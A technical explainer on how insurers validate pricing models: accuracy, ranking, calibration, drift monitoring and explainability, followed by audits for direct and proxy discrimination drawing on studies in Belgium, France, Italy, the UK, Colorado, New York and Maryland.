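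Suppose a portfolio consists of two equal groups, with true frequencies of 0.05 and 0.15 claims a year. A flat model predicts 0.10 for everyone, which is the correct overall average. When the true frequency is μ and the prediction is m, the expected deviance exceeds that of the correct prediction by 2 × [μ ln(μ/m) − μ + m]. For the safer group this is 2 × [0.05 ln(0.5) − 0.05 + 0.10], or 0.031. For the riskier group it is 2 × [0.15 ln(1.5) − 0.15 + 0.10], or 0.022. The correct model therefore lowers the expected deviance by about 0.026 per policy, although both models predict the same total.

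The flat model's expected deviance is 0.477 and the correct model's is 0.451, an improvement of only about 5%, even though one group is three times as risky as the other. The remaining deviance is due to chance, since no model can predict which individuals will crash. A small holdout set can therefore miss a real improvement. With 100 holdout policies, the standard error of the difference in deviance is 0.031, which is larger than the difference. With 1,000 policies it is 0.010, and the correct model will usually have the lower deviance.

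Deviance reflects errors in both the ranking and the level of prices, but a single number does not show where they are. Which model scores best can also depend on the deviance formula. Validators check this with a Murphy diagram, which plots each model's error at every possible price threshold. A model whose curve is lower at every threshold scores better under every measure that rewards an accurate average. The curves of similarly good models usually cross, so their ranking can depend on the measure.

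### Ranking

The Gini index measures how well a model sorts customers by risk. The validator sorts the holdout policies from the highest prediction to the lowest and plots the cumulative share of claims against the cumulative share of cover. The formula is

Gini = A / B

where A is the area between this curve and the diagonal, and B is the area that results from sorting the policies by their actual claims, the best possible order. In the example, the riskier half of the customers makes 75% of the claims. The correct model has an A of 0.125, B is about 0.456, and the Gini index is 0.27. The flat model scores zero because it ranks nobody above anybody else.

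The formula for the Gini index replaces each prediction by its rank (*Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration*, 2022), so the index cannot detect a wrong price level. If an insurer doubles every prediction, the index stays at 0.27. A validator should check that both models have the right price level before using the Gini index to choose between them.

A lift chart shows both how well a model ranks risks and how close its predictions are to actual costs. The validator sorts policies by predicted price, divides them into perhaps ten bands with equal amounts of cover, and plots the average prediction and average actual cost for each band. For a good model, the line of predictions is steep and the actual costs follow it closely.

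A double-lift chart compares two models where they disagree. The validator sorts policies into bands by the ratio of the two prices (price B / price A) and plots both average prices and the actual cost in each band. Henckaerts and colleagues did this for the Belgian motor portfolio with five bands. The boosted trees were closer to the actual claims in the two outer bands, where the models disagreed most, and the GLM was closer in the three middle ones. Replacing the GLM with the boosted trees would have moved prices in the right direction in the outer bands, but too far. The boosted trees' price averaged 78% of the GLM price in the lowest band, where actual claims were 84% of the GLM price, and 130% in the highest band, where actual claims were 121%.

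### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predictions agree with observed losses on average. The basic check is the ratio

A/E = actual claims / expected claims

for the whole portfolio and for each segment, such as diesel cars or drivers under 25. A ratio of 1.10 means that claims were 10% higher than the model predicted. The standard error of the ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of expected claims. A segment with 100 expected claims can easily be 20% off by chance, while 20% in a segment with 10,000 expected claims is a serious error. A validator who checks 200 segments of a perfect model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about ten alarms.

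Four models of the two-group portfolio show why validators need several tests:

| Model | Predictions for the safer and riskier group | A/E overall | Gini | Expected deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 and 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.451 |
| Flat | 0.10 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.477 |
| Exaggerated | 0.02 and 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.470 |
| Doubled | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.513 |

The exaggerated model predicts total claims exactly, ranks the two groups correctly, and has lower deviance than the flat model, but it charges the safer group only 40% of its true cost. Calculating A/E for each price band reveals this error, because the ratio is 2.5 in the lower band. The same check misses the flat model's error, because that model has only one price band, which is right on average. To detect that error, the validator has to compare actual and expected claims by a characteristic that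 distinguishes the two groups, whether or not the model uses it.

Statisticians can also split the deviance into three parts: deviance = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration. Uncertainty is the deviance of the flat model, discrimination is the reduction from separating risks, and miscalibration is the increase from charging the wrong amounts. The exaggerated model gains 0.026 from discrimination but loses 0.018 of that through miscalibration.

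These averages can mislead when policies last for different lengths of time. Suppose one driver has a full year of cover and no claim, while another crashes after three months and cancels. Their yearly claim frequencies are 0 and 4, which average 2, but together they had one claim in 1.25 years of cover, a frequency of 0.8. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, recommends weighting every check by time on cover. In a simulated portfolio from that paper, with premiums between 800 and 1,200, prices look perfectly calibrated when every policy counts equally. Weighting by time on cover shows that the cheaper policies are underpriced by about 42 a year and the more expensive ones overpriced by 25.

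### Stability when refitted

Insurers refit their models regularly, and customers notice if their premiums jump when their risk hasn't changed. To test stability, a validator refits the model on a different sample or with a different random seed and calculates the average of |new price / old price − 1| over the same customers. A high value suggests that the model is fitting noise, even if its deviance barely changes.

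Henckaerts and colleagues fitted each type of model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the Belgian data each time. For claim frequency, the best number of trees in a random forest, which averages many independent trees, ranged from 100 to 5,000. A single decision tree produced a visibly different age curve in each run, while the boosted trees gave steadier results. For some customers, the single tree also predicted fewer claims after a worse claims history, which would be hard for an insurer to defend. Some boosting software lets the modeller prevent this by requiring the prediction to rise with past claims.

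### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the insurer watches for drift. It can monitor the inputs, the errors or both. For an input such as the driver's age, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions:

KS = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between an input's cumulative distribution curves in two datasets. If the share of drivers under 25 rises from 10% to 20%, the statistic for driver age is at least 0.10. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, so for car age it is one year if every car in the portfolio becomes a year older. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, lists both measures. They detect a change in the customers, which may be harmless if the model prices the new customers correctly.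 They miss concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to losses, such as a rise in repair costs for the same cars and drivers.

Concept drift shows up in A/E only after claims arrive. An insurer with 12,000 policies and an annual claim frequency of 0.10 expects 100 claims a month. If the true frequency rises by 10%, that adds ten claims a month, which is about the size of the ordinary monthly fluctuation. After four months the excess is 40 claims and the ordinary fluctuation is 20, so the rise begins to stand out. Late reporting adds to the wait. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies this delay in risk models and warns that a firm relying on one detection method will have blind spots it doesn't know about. A motor insurer can reduce the wait by also tracking repair invoices, which arrive before the final cost of a claim is known.

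Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an insurer tests every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) introduces PITMonitor, a method that limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. For each outcome, it calculates the probability that the model had given to a result that low or lower. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method accumulates evidence of any departure from this pattern. After a long stable period, the old data outweigh the new, so PITMonitor may detect a change late or miss it, for example when repair costs jump after a tariff has worked well for three years. An insurer would probably need to restart the monitor at intervals or run a simple A/E check beside it.

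*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Most statistical methods cover only detection. An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the insurer has to decide in advance who receives it, who investigates, and whether to refit the model or raise all prices by a fixed percentage as an interim measure.

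### Results on motor insurance data

The Belgian study was an early full comparison of GLMs with tree-based methods. Boosted trees had the lowest holdout deviance for claim frequency in all six runs, followed by the GLM, the random forest and the single tree. No method was consistently best for claim severity. The study used data from a single year, so it could not test whether the boosted trees' advantage would last.

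Later comparisons included neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) compares models on several motor portfolios. A hybrid that starts from the boosted trees' prediction and learns corrections to it performed well. In one set of significance tests, it beat all but one of the other models, and none beat it. On Norwegian data, the tests showed only that the plain neural network was worse than the others. The hybrid's success suggests that networks are more useful for refining a good tariff than for replacing it.

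The French motor liability data have become a standard benchmark. Wüthrich's 2026 results come from models fitted to 610,206 policies and tested on another 67,801:

| Model | Holdout deviance (× 100) | Share of the boosted trees' gain over the flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 47.967 | 0% |
| GLM | 45.435 | 70% |
| Neural network with pairs of inputs | 44.615 | 93% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 44.372 | 100% |

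Wüthrich resampled the test policies many times to see whether chance could explain the gap between the boosted trees and the network. The gap of 0.243 had a standard deviation of 0.057, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It arose mostly among the third of policies with the highest predicted frequency. All the models predicted an overall frequency between 7.31% and 7.40%, close to the observed 7.35%. The boosted trees had lower deviance than the network but looked slightly less well calibrated in the middle price bands. Researchers have used this dataset for years, so some of their model designs may suit it better than they would suit a new portfolio.

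In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) compared ten models on French accidental damage claims from 2012 to 2021. The explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each factor and a limited number of two-factor effects, which a modeller can print as heat maps. For claim severity, it had the lowest holdout deviance, 0.7318, against 0.7332 for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, and 0.7364 for a GLM. XGBoost had the lowest deviance on the training data, which suggests some overfitting.

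The differences are small, and the significance tests conflict. XGBoost is better than the GLM on one test, but another shows the reverse, which is hard to reconcile with XGBoost's lower deviance on the same claims. The benchmark is also slightly biased towards the GLM, because the researchers derived the GLM's categories from the explainable boosting machine's curves.

### Explaining a model's prices

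Accuracy tests do not show why a model gives one customer a higher price than another. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, propose that actuaries, supervisors and representatives of the public agree on the questions an explanation must answer. For example, a customer may want to know why a colleague with a similar car pays less.

Partial dependence plots are the most familiar tool. For an input x and the other characteristics z of n customers, the plotted value is

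PD(x) = (1/n) × [f(x, z₁) + f(x, z₂) + … + f(x, zₙ)]

Permutation importance shuffles one input among customers and divides the model's new error by its original error. When inputs are correlated, both tools create customers who cannot exist. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms. The model has no data on such people, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, but they still count towards the average.

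Partial dependence plots can mislead because they can differ sharply between two models that set the same prices. Suppose half the drivers in a portfolio are 20 years old, have held a licence for two years and make 0.15 claims a year. The others are 60, have held a licence for forty years and make 0.08 claims a year. One model uses only age and another uses only licence years, and each real customer gets the same price from both. The plot for the age model shows a strong effect of age and none of licence years, while the plot for the other model shows the reverse. A supervisor using these plots to check whether young drivers pay more would get opposite answers for the same tariff.

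Shapley values divide the difference between a customer's prediction and the average among the inputs. The method comes from game theory. With two inputs, the share of age is

φ(age) = ½ [v(age) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(licence)]

where v is the expected prediction when only the inputs in brackets are known. For a 20-year-old in the example, the prediction is 0.15, the average is 0.115 and the difference is 0.035. There are two common ways to calculate v. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Applied to the age model, it gives age the whole 0.035 and experience nothing, which describes the formula correctly but depends on which of two interchangeable inputs the algorithm happened to pick. The observational version takes the correlation into account and gives each input 0.0175, even though the model does not use experience at all. Neither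 number measures what causes accidents. The difference matters in disputes over whether a permitted factor stands in for a protected one.

Interactions between inputs can also flatten a partial dependence plot. This happens in a simulated case from Delcaillau and colleagues, who attribute the flat plot to correlation even though their inputs are independent. Ordinary Shapley values also compress interactions into one number per input. Krúpová and colleagues found that for one sampled claim, XGBoost's prediction involved combinations of up to eight factors, and that the ordinary values understated the importance of the driver's age.

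One response is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In an additive model without interactions, interventional Shapley values exactly reproduce the model's own curves, as Krúpová and colleagues confirmed on their data. The accuracy an insurer gives up depends on the task. For claim severity, the explainable boosting machine was the best model, and the GLM achieved about 94% of its gain over a flat prediction. For French claim frequency, the GLM achieved only 70% of the boosted trees' gain, but the network limited to pairs of inputs achieved 93%. Most of the useful structure in motor data therefore seems to involve one or two factors at a time, so a supervisor can reasonably ask an insurer to justify anything more complex. Kuo and Lupton point out, however, that a GLM with many transformed factors and interactions can be as hard to follow as a black box.

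### Accelerated underwriting in life insurance

A motor insurer learns within months whether its predicted claim frequencies are right, but a life insurer may wait decades to check its mortality predictions, because most people who buy a policy at 35 will live for a long time. Traditionally, life insurance applicants give blood and urine samples, and an underwriter uses the results and their medical records to assign them to a risk class. In accelerated underwriting, a model uses the application form and data such as prescription records to identify low-risk applicants, who skip the medical tests. The rest go through the full process.

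An insurer can test a model that selects applicants to skip laboratory tests by running it on past applicants, whose results it already has. But those applicants knew that they would give samples, so smokers had little reason to lie about smoking. Once word spreads that many people skip the tests, more applicants may hide a condition, and the insurer cannot tell from the past data how many will.

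Insurers check a model in live use with a random holdout. They select a small share of the applicants whom the model has cleared to skip medical tests and send them through full medical underwriting anyway. The selection has to be random because picking suspicious cases would exaggerate the model's errors. Insurers then compare the risk class each applicant would have received without the tests with the class the tests support.

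The cost of the errors is the mortality slippage, the extra deaths that follow from skipping medical tests, as a percentage of the deaths the insurer would otherwise expect. If p is the share of applicants who belong in a given class and r is the mortality of that class relative to the one the model assigned, then

slippage = (sum of p × r over all classes) − 1

Suppose 500 applicants go through the random holdout. The tests confirm that 460 were assigned the right class. Another 30 belong in a class with 1.5 times the mortality of the one they were assigned, and 10 have conditions that quadruple it, so the insurer would have refused them. The average relative mortality is (460 × 1 + 30 × 1.5 + 10 × 4) / 500, or 1.09, so the slippage is 9%, and the 10 serious cases account for two-thirds of it. Because there are so few of these cases, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the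 true slippage could well be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

This is a forecast based on assumed death rates for each class, and confirming it from actual deaths takes a long time. If 10,000 healthy customers have a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,000, the insurer expects 10 deaths a year, and slippage of 9% adds about one. Over ten years, the expected total is 109 deaths instead of 100, but the total ordinarily fluctuates by about 10. The random holdout gives a usable estimate much sooner. This estimate can still be too low if applicants withdraw when they learn that they must take the tests, because those with something to hide are the most likely to withdraw. Slippage also depends on the applicants' ages, the largest policy the programme allows and the data available to the model, so one insurer's figure is a poor estimate of another's.

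### What holdout tests cannot show

All tests on past data rely on the future resembling that data. Wüthrich's formulas, for example, assume that the test policies come from the same distribution as the policies the insurer will price. A time split checks this assumption for one past year, but it cannot show the effect of a new injury compensation law or of a type of car that nobody has insured before.

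Old records also do not show how customers will react to new prices. Suppose every driver costs 200 euros a year in claims, but the model's errors lead it to charge half of them 180 and the other half 220. On holdout data, A/E is exactly 1. In a market where people compare prices, perhaps 30% of those offered 180 will buy, but only 10% of those offered 220. Three-quarters of the new customers then pay 180, the average premium is 190, and the insurer loses an average of 10 euros per customer. *A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance* (2025) gives a formula linking a model's accuracy to the share of premiums spent on claims. The formula leaves out competitors and requires an estimate of how strongly customers respond to price, which each insurer must obtain separately for each product. An insurer could measure this response by varying some prices at random,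 where the law allows it.

Tests of an underwriting model have another gap, because the insurer never observes the claims of people it refused. If the model wrongly rejects applicants with a well-controlled illness, the insurer's later claims data will not reveal the error. The random holdout does not help, since it includes only applicants the model approved. To find the error, the insurer would have to accept some applicants it would normally refuse, or obtain data from a competitor that insures such people.

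Finally, some losses are missing from the data. Henckaerts and colleagues, like earlier researchers who used the Belgian portfolio, removed very large claims before fitting their models. A single injury claim of 5 million euros would have added 19% to the total of the claims they kept, and no test on those claims could show whether premiums are high enough to cover one that large. Motor insurers usually price such claims separately, using industry data or reinsurers' quotes. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers depend on simulations that they can rarely compare with actual losses.

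## Audits for unfair discrimination in prices

A pricing model that passes every test on holdout data can still be illegal. Many laws forbid insurers to price by race, and EU law forbids pricing by sex. Insurers usually comply by leaving these characteristics out of their models. This prevents direct discrimination, in which the price depends on the characteristic itself, but not proxy discrimination, in which prices differ between protected groups because permitted factors stand in for group membership.

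### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Suppose an insurer has customers in two postcodes, Northside and Southside. Members of a protected group, D, cost 200 a year in claims wherever they live, and everyone else costs 100. Group D makes up 70% of customers in Northside and 10% in Southside. The insurer removes group membership from its data and fits a model to postcode alone. Claims average 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in Northside and 110 in Southside, so the insurer charges those amounts. A Northside customer outside group D therefore pays 170, even though their expected claims are 100.

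A pricing model can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. A boosted tree model keeps any split that reduces its errors, and address, occupation and type of car together may reveal group membership much better than postcode alone.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, define three prices for a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected characteristics d:

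- best-estimate price: μ(x, d) = the expected claims cost given both x and d
- unawareness price: μ(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)
- discrimination-free price: μ*(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d)

P(d | x) is the group's share among customers with the same permitted characteristics, and this term introduces the proxy effect. P(d) is normally the group's share of the whole portfolio, which is the same for every customer. Group D makes up 40% of customers in the two postcodes combined, so the discrimination-free price is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 in both.

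| Price | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 200 for group D, 100 for others | 200 for group D, 100 for others |
| Unawareness (the best estimate from postcode alone) | 170 | 110 |
| Discrimination-free | 140 | 140 |

The insurer needs the protected data to remove their influence on prices. It first fits a model that includes group membership, which in this example shows that postcode has no effect of its own, and then averages the model's predictions over the groups. If a dangerous junction raised everybody's claims in Northside, the model would show a postcode effect and the discrimination-free price would still be higher there.

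Few insurers know their customers' race, however. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that can be trained when only some customers have disclosed their group. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete information, and much more accurate than one trained only on the customers who had disclosed. The method does not correct a poor estimate of a group's costs, so if the data include few members of group D, the figure of 200 may be wrong.

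### Objections to the discrimination-free price

The discrimination-free price can fail other fairness tests. Suppose Northside's roads double everyone's claims, to 400 for group D and 200 for others. The discrimination-free prices are then 280 in Northside and 140 elsewhere. Members of group D mostly live in Northside, so they pay 262.50 on average, while others pay 175. These prices fail demographic parity, which requires equal averages. Lindholm and colleagues accept such a gap because it comes from a permitted factor that affects everyone's costs. Someone who thinks that past discrimination confined group D to Northside may not accept it.

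The same prices bring in 210 per customer against average claims of 225, so the insurer must raise them all by about 7% or change the weights used to average over the groups. Other methods give different prices. In a simulated example in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), the proposed premium for the riskiest customers is higher than the best estimate for men, the costlier group. The discrimination-free price is a weighted average of the best estimates for men and women, so it always lies between them.

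Actuaries have a more basic objection, which is that a price of 140 is not actuarially fair. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes actuarial fairness as their traditional benchmark, under which each premium equals the expected loss, so equal risks pay equal prices. At 140, members of group D pay 60 less than they cost and everyone else pays 40 more. An insurer that charged 140 on its own would also face adverse selection, because rivals could undercut it in Southside, but a rule that bound all insurers would prevent this.

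The unawareness price also charges equal risks different amounts, which weakens the fairness objection. A customer outside group D who costs the insurer 100 pays 170 in Northside and 110 in Southside. Only the best-estimate price meets the actuarial standard, and the law forbids it. The practical choice is therefore between two prices that depart from actuarial fairness, and the unawareness price is usually closer to actual costs on average.

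### Colorado's law and New York's circular letter

Colorado's 2021 law requires insurers to ensure that external consumer data, and models that use them, do not lead to unfair discrimination. These data, such as credit or shopping histories, come from outside the traditional application. The Colorado Division of Insurance started with life insurers, adopting governance rules on 21 September 2023 and releasing a draft testing rule a week later.

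Life insurers generally do not record applicants' race. Troutman Pepper (2023), a law firm, explains that the draft would have them infer it from names and locations with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts from the racial make-up of everyone with the applicant's surname, then updates it for the first name and the neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, first name, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(area | group)

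Suppose there are only two groups, and people with the applicant's surname are equally likely to be Black or white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds are 1 × 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, so the method gives an 86% probability that the applicant is Black.

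The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Quantitative Testing Regulation* would require life insurers to compare approval rates and premiums for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. If an insurer found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in the premium per $1,000 of cover, it would have to test which external data contributed to the gap.

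Errors in the inferred labels can change whether an insurer passes. Suppose the true gap in approval rates is six points, 20% of the applicants labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the insurer measures a gap of 6 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 4.5 points and passes. But the method also tends to label white residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black, which exaggerates the racial gap if the insurer rejects more applicants from those neighbourhoods whatever their race.

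The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, presented its own version of the testing rule in June 2024, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Colorado extended its governance rules to private motor and health insurers in October 2025, but by June 2026, five years after the law passed, it had still not adopted a testing rule. That month it reissued a bulletin that excuses life, private motor and health insurers from describing their discrimination tests in annual reports until it adopts the rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026).

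New York's insurance department set out a procedure without a numerical threshold in its Circular Letter No. 7 of 11 July 2024, which covers external data and AI systems in underwriting and pricing. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a three-step assessment that insurers must document. The insurer first checks whether its use of the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it looks for a legitimate and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory method that meets the same business need.

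Under the unawareness price, members of group D pay 162.50 on average and others pay 125, so the insurer would have to explain the difference. It could cite Northside's higher claims. It would then have to consider alternatives, an obvious one being the discrimination-free price. The outcome depends on how much accuracy New York expects an insurer to give up.

### Quotes for invented Italian drivers

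An outsider can look for direct discrimination by requesting quotes for invented customers who differ in only one characteristic. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, did this for sex and birthplace. IVASS, the Italian supervisor, had asked insurers in 2014 to stop taking country of birth into account.

In July 2020 the researchers entered 2,160 driver profiles on a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. The profiles combined sex and birthplace with age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history. For each of the 180 combinations of the other factors, they requested quotes for all twelve pairings of sex and birthplace in random order. For 71 of these combinations, they repeated the first request at the end to measure how much prices fluctuate for an unchanged driver.

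*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, other foreign birthplaces and extra characteristics such as education. The table shows the median price difference from an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, based on the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Birthplace | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €7 | €2 |
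| Naples | €53 | €113 |
| Romania | €39 | not tested |
| Ghana | €84 | not tested |
| Laos | €78 | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | €252 |
| China | not tested | €128 |
| Same profile, repeated request | €0 | €0 |

In 2020, 89% of the repeated requests gave prices within €5 of each other, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs that differed in birthplace. Chance cannot explain this difference. The rise for Naples is harder to interpret, because the companies and the mix of profiles changed between the audits.

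The surcharge for drivers born in Laos can hardly come from claims data, since only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. Fabris and colleagues suspect it reflects a subjective and perhaps inadvertent choice. Four of the nine companies seemed to use neither sex nor birthplace, so insurers can evidently do business without them. During an earlier official investigation, one company said it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got a licence, because traffic rules differ between countries. But an insurer could ask drivers where they got their licence, and foreign traffic rules cannot explain a surcharge on people born in Naples.

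The median price difference between women and men was zero in both audits, but individual women and men often got different prices. In 2020, only 39% of the pairs were within €5. Some of the gaps arose because companies were missing from the results. Among the 5% of pairs where the cheapest quote favoured men most, the company that gave the man his cheapest price was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. Age also affected the number of quotes, with 18-year-olds seeing 7.1 on average and 32-year-olds 9.8.

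Rondina and colleagues also found a median price difference of €278 between living in Naples and in Milan. They doubt that risk justifies it, because Milan had more accidents and a higher death rate. Accident counts are weak evidence here, since insurers' costs also depend on repair bills, injury payments and fraud. The finding on birthplace does not have this weakness, because IVASS objects to any use of birthplace, regardless of claims data.

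### The "ethnicity penalty" in British motor insurance

British insurers do not ask about ethnicity, so testers cannot vary it in a quote request. Citizens Advice, a charity, varied the postcode instead. In 2022 its testers made 649 requests for six invented customers in eight postcodes, keeping details such as job and car the same. The charity found a penalty of at least £280 a year in postcodes where more than half the residents belonged to ethnic minorities, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*.

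In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) also analysed what 15,000 people the charity had advised on debt paid. After adjusting for age, sex and income, they estimated that people of colour paid £864 a year and white people £616. Their regression explained only about 20% of the variation in cost and included no data on location, car or past claims. People who seek debt advice may also differ from other drivers.

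LBC's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reports the Association of British Insurers' reply that its members never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if their other rating factors match. This answers a charge of direct discrimination, but an insurer that charges 170 to everyone in Northside could truthfully give the same reply. Hann and colleagues argue that the prices may be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers practices that apply to everyone but disadvantage a protected group. Such practices are lawful if they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

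The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British insurers treat customers, could obtain data that the charity lacked. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, used 6.1 million policies from firms with 57% of the market. Each record included the premium and the insurer's estimate of expected claims cost. The researchers matched addresses to census figures for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, then compared premiums after adjusting for expected claims, age group, urban or rural location and policy features.

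In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627, almost £300 more than in comparison areas before adjustment. Only £28 of the difference remained unexplained after adjustment. In Ipswich, where 6% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, £4 remained unexplained. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, FCA director Reynolds suggests that the remainder might reflect overheads or risk factors missing from the cost estimates, such as motoring convictions, but doubts that the FCA can ever know the cause.

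The FCA's evidence counts strongly against insurers adding an arbitrary surcharge in diverse areas. It is much weaker against proxy discrimination, because the control for risk comes from the insurers' own models. In the two-postcode example, the unawareness price equals the expected claims cost, so the FCA's regression would find no unexplained price difference, even though the whole difference of 60 is a proxy effect. Using actual claims by area would not reveal the effect either, because Northside's claims average 170. Barakov and colleagues found that actual claims also rose with the minority share, but 53% of the values were zero or missing, and they could not repeat the regression with this data.

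In a July 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Citizens Advice accepted that risk largely explained the price differences, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026). Its remaining complaint is that nobody followed up with help for people who face high premiums, a concern about affordability that applies even when prices accurately reflect risk.

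### Allstate's retention model

Prices can also become unfair when an insurer adjusts the technical price for reasons unrelated to risk, such as how likely a customer is to leave after an increase. Tests of a claims model do not detect this practice, called price optimization. A 2013 filing by Allstate, a large US insurer, is a rare example that outsiders can examine, because Maryland published prices for 92,792 individual policies.

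Allstate had a new risk model and wanted to move customers gradually from their old prices to the new ones. It adjusted the size of each step with a model of how customers react to price changes. The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigates technology, compared each customer's current price, the new risk price and the price Allstate proposed to charge:

- About 52.5% would have received a decrease or no change. Their median overpayment was $150.04 for six months, and their median discount would have been $1.92.
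- About 45.5% would have received an increase of up to about 5%, although the median increase they needed to reach the risk price was 21.8%.
- About 2% would have received increases of 9.5% to 20%. All of them were already paying at least $1,883.97.

Two 32-year-old men in the same county illustrate the difference. Each man's risk price was almost 22% above his current price. Under the proposed changes, the man paying $814.48 would have paid 4.8% more, and the man paying $2,617.42 would have paid 20% more. The Markup fitted a small decision tree to the data, with current price among the inputs, and it predicted the category of 99.69% of the customers held back for testing. The proposed changes therefore followed current prices closely, but the tree does not show how Allstate's own model, which had dozens of inputs, produced them.

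Customers aged 63 or over made up 19% of the portfolio and 26% of those in the discount category. Areas where more than 75% of residents were not white had a disproportionate share of the large increases. That comparison uses the racial make-up of postcodes because the filing did not record customers' race.

Maryland's supervisor rejected the filing as unfairly discriminatory. Allstate told The Markup that its plans comply with state law, that the proposal aimed to limit disruption for customers, and that the analysis was misleading because the company never used the plan. It had also told Georgia's supervisor that its method was not price optimization and did no harm, because increases and decreases cancelled out. Even so, some customers would pay more so that others could pay less. The Markup found retention models in Allstate's current motor pricing in at least ten states, though the company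 varies them by state and their effects may differ. Documents in a later California case allege that Allstate overcharged loyal customers there by $1 billion, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

### What outsiders can infer without claims data

| Data available | What an outsider can establish | What stays open |
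|---|---|---|
| Quotes for matched invented customers | Whether a characteristic directly changes the price | Whether permitted factors act as proxies |
| Premiums and the make-up of each area | Whether some areas pay more | Whether their claims cost more |
| Premiums and the insurer's cost estimates | Whether prices depart from those estimates | Whether the estimates are accurate or rely on proxies |
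| Claims and group membership for individuals | Whether a permitted factor predicts claims within each group | Which standard of fairness to apply |

Studies of US postcodes have reached different conclusions depending on their data and method. According to Fabris and colleagues, Harrington and Niehaus looked for higher insurance profits in Missouri postcodes with more minority residents and found no evidence of discrimination. Ong and Stoll collected 836 quotes that differed only by postcode and, after accounting for risk factors, found higher premiums where more residents were poor or Black.

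The choice of statistical method can also change an audit's result. Using public premium data for 34 Illinois insurers, the actuarial researcher Fei Huang found no proxy discrimination at any of them with the usual formula for standard errors, but a significant effect at all 34 with a corrected formula. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that Huang presents this as an illustration of the method, because the data consist of neighbourhood averages and inferred demographics.

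A supervisor could get better evidence by asking a sample of customers to state their ethnicity and linking the answers to their claims. The sample would have to be large. If customers in one group make an average of 0.10 claims a year and those in another make 0.11, the supervisor needs about 16,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's data. Checking whether a postcode predicts claims within each group would take many more customers.

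## Expert review of catastrophe models before use

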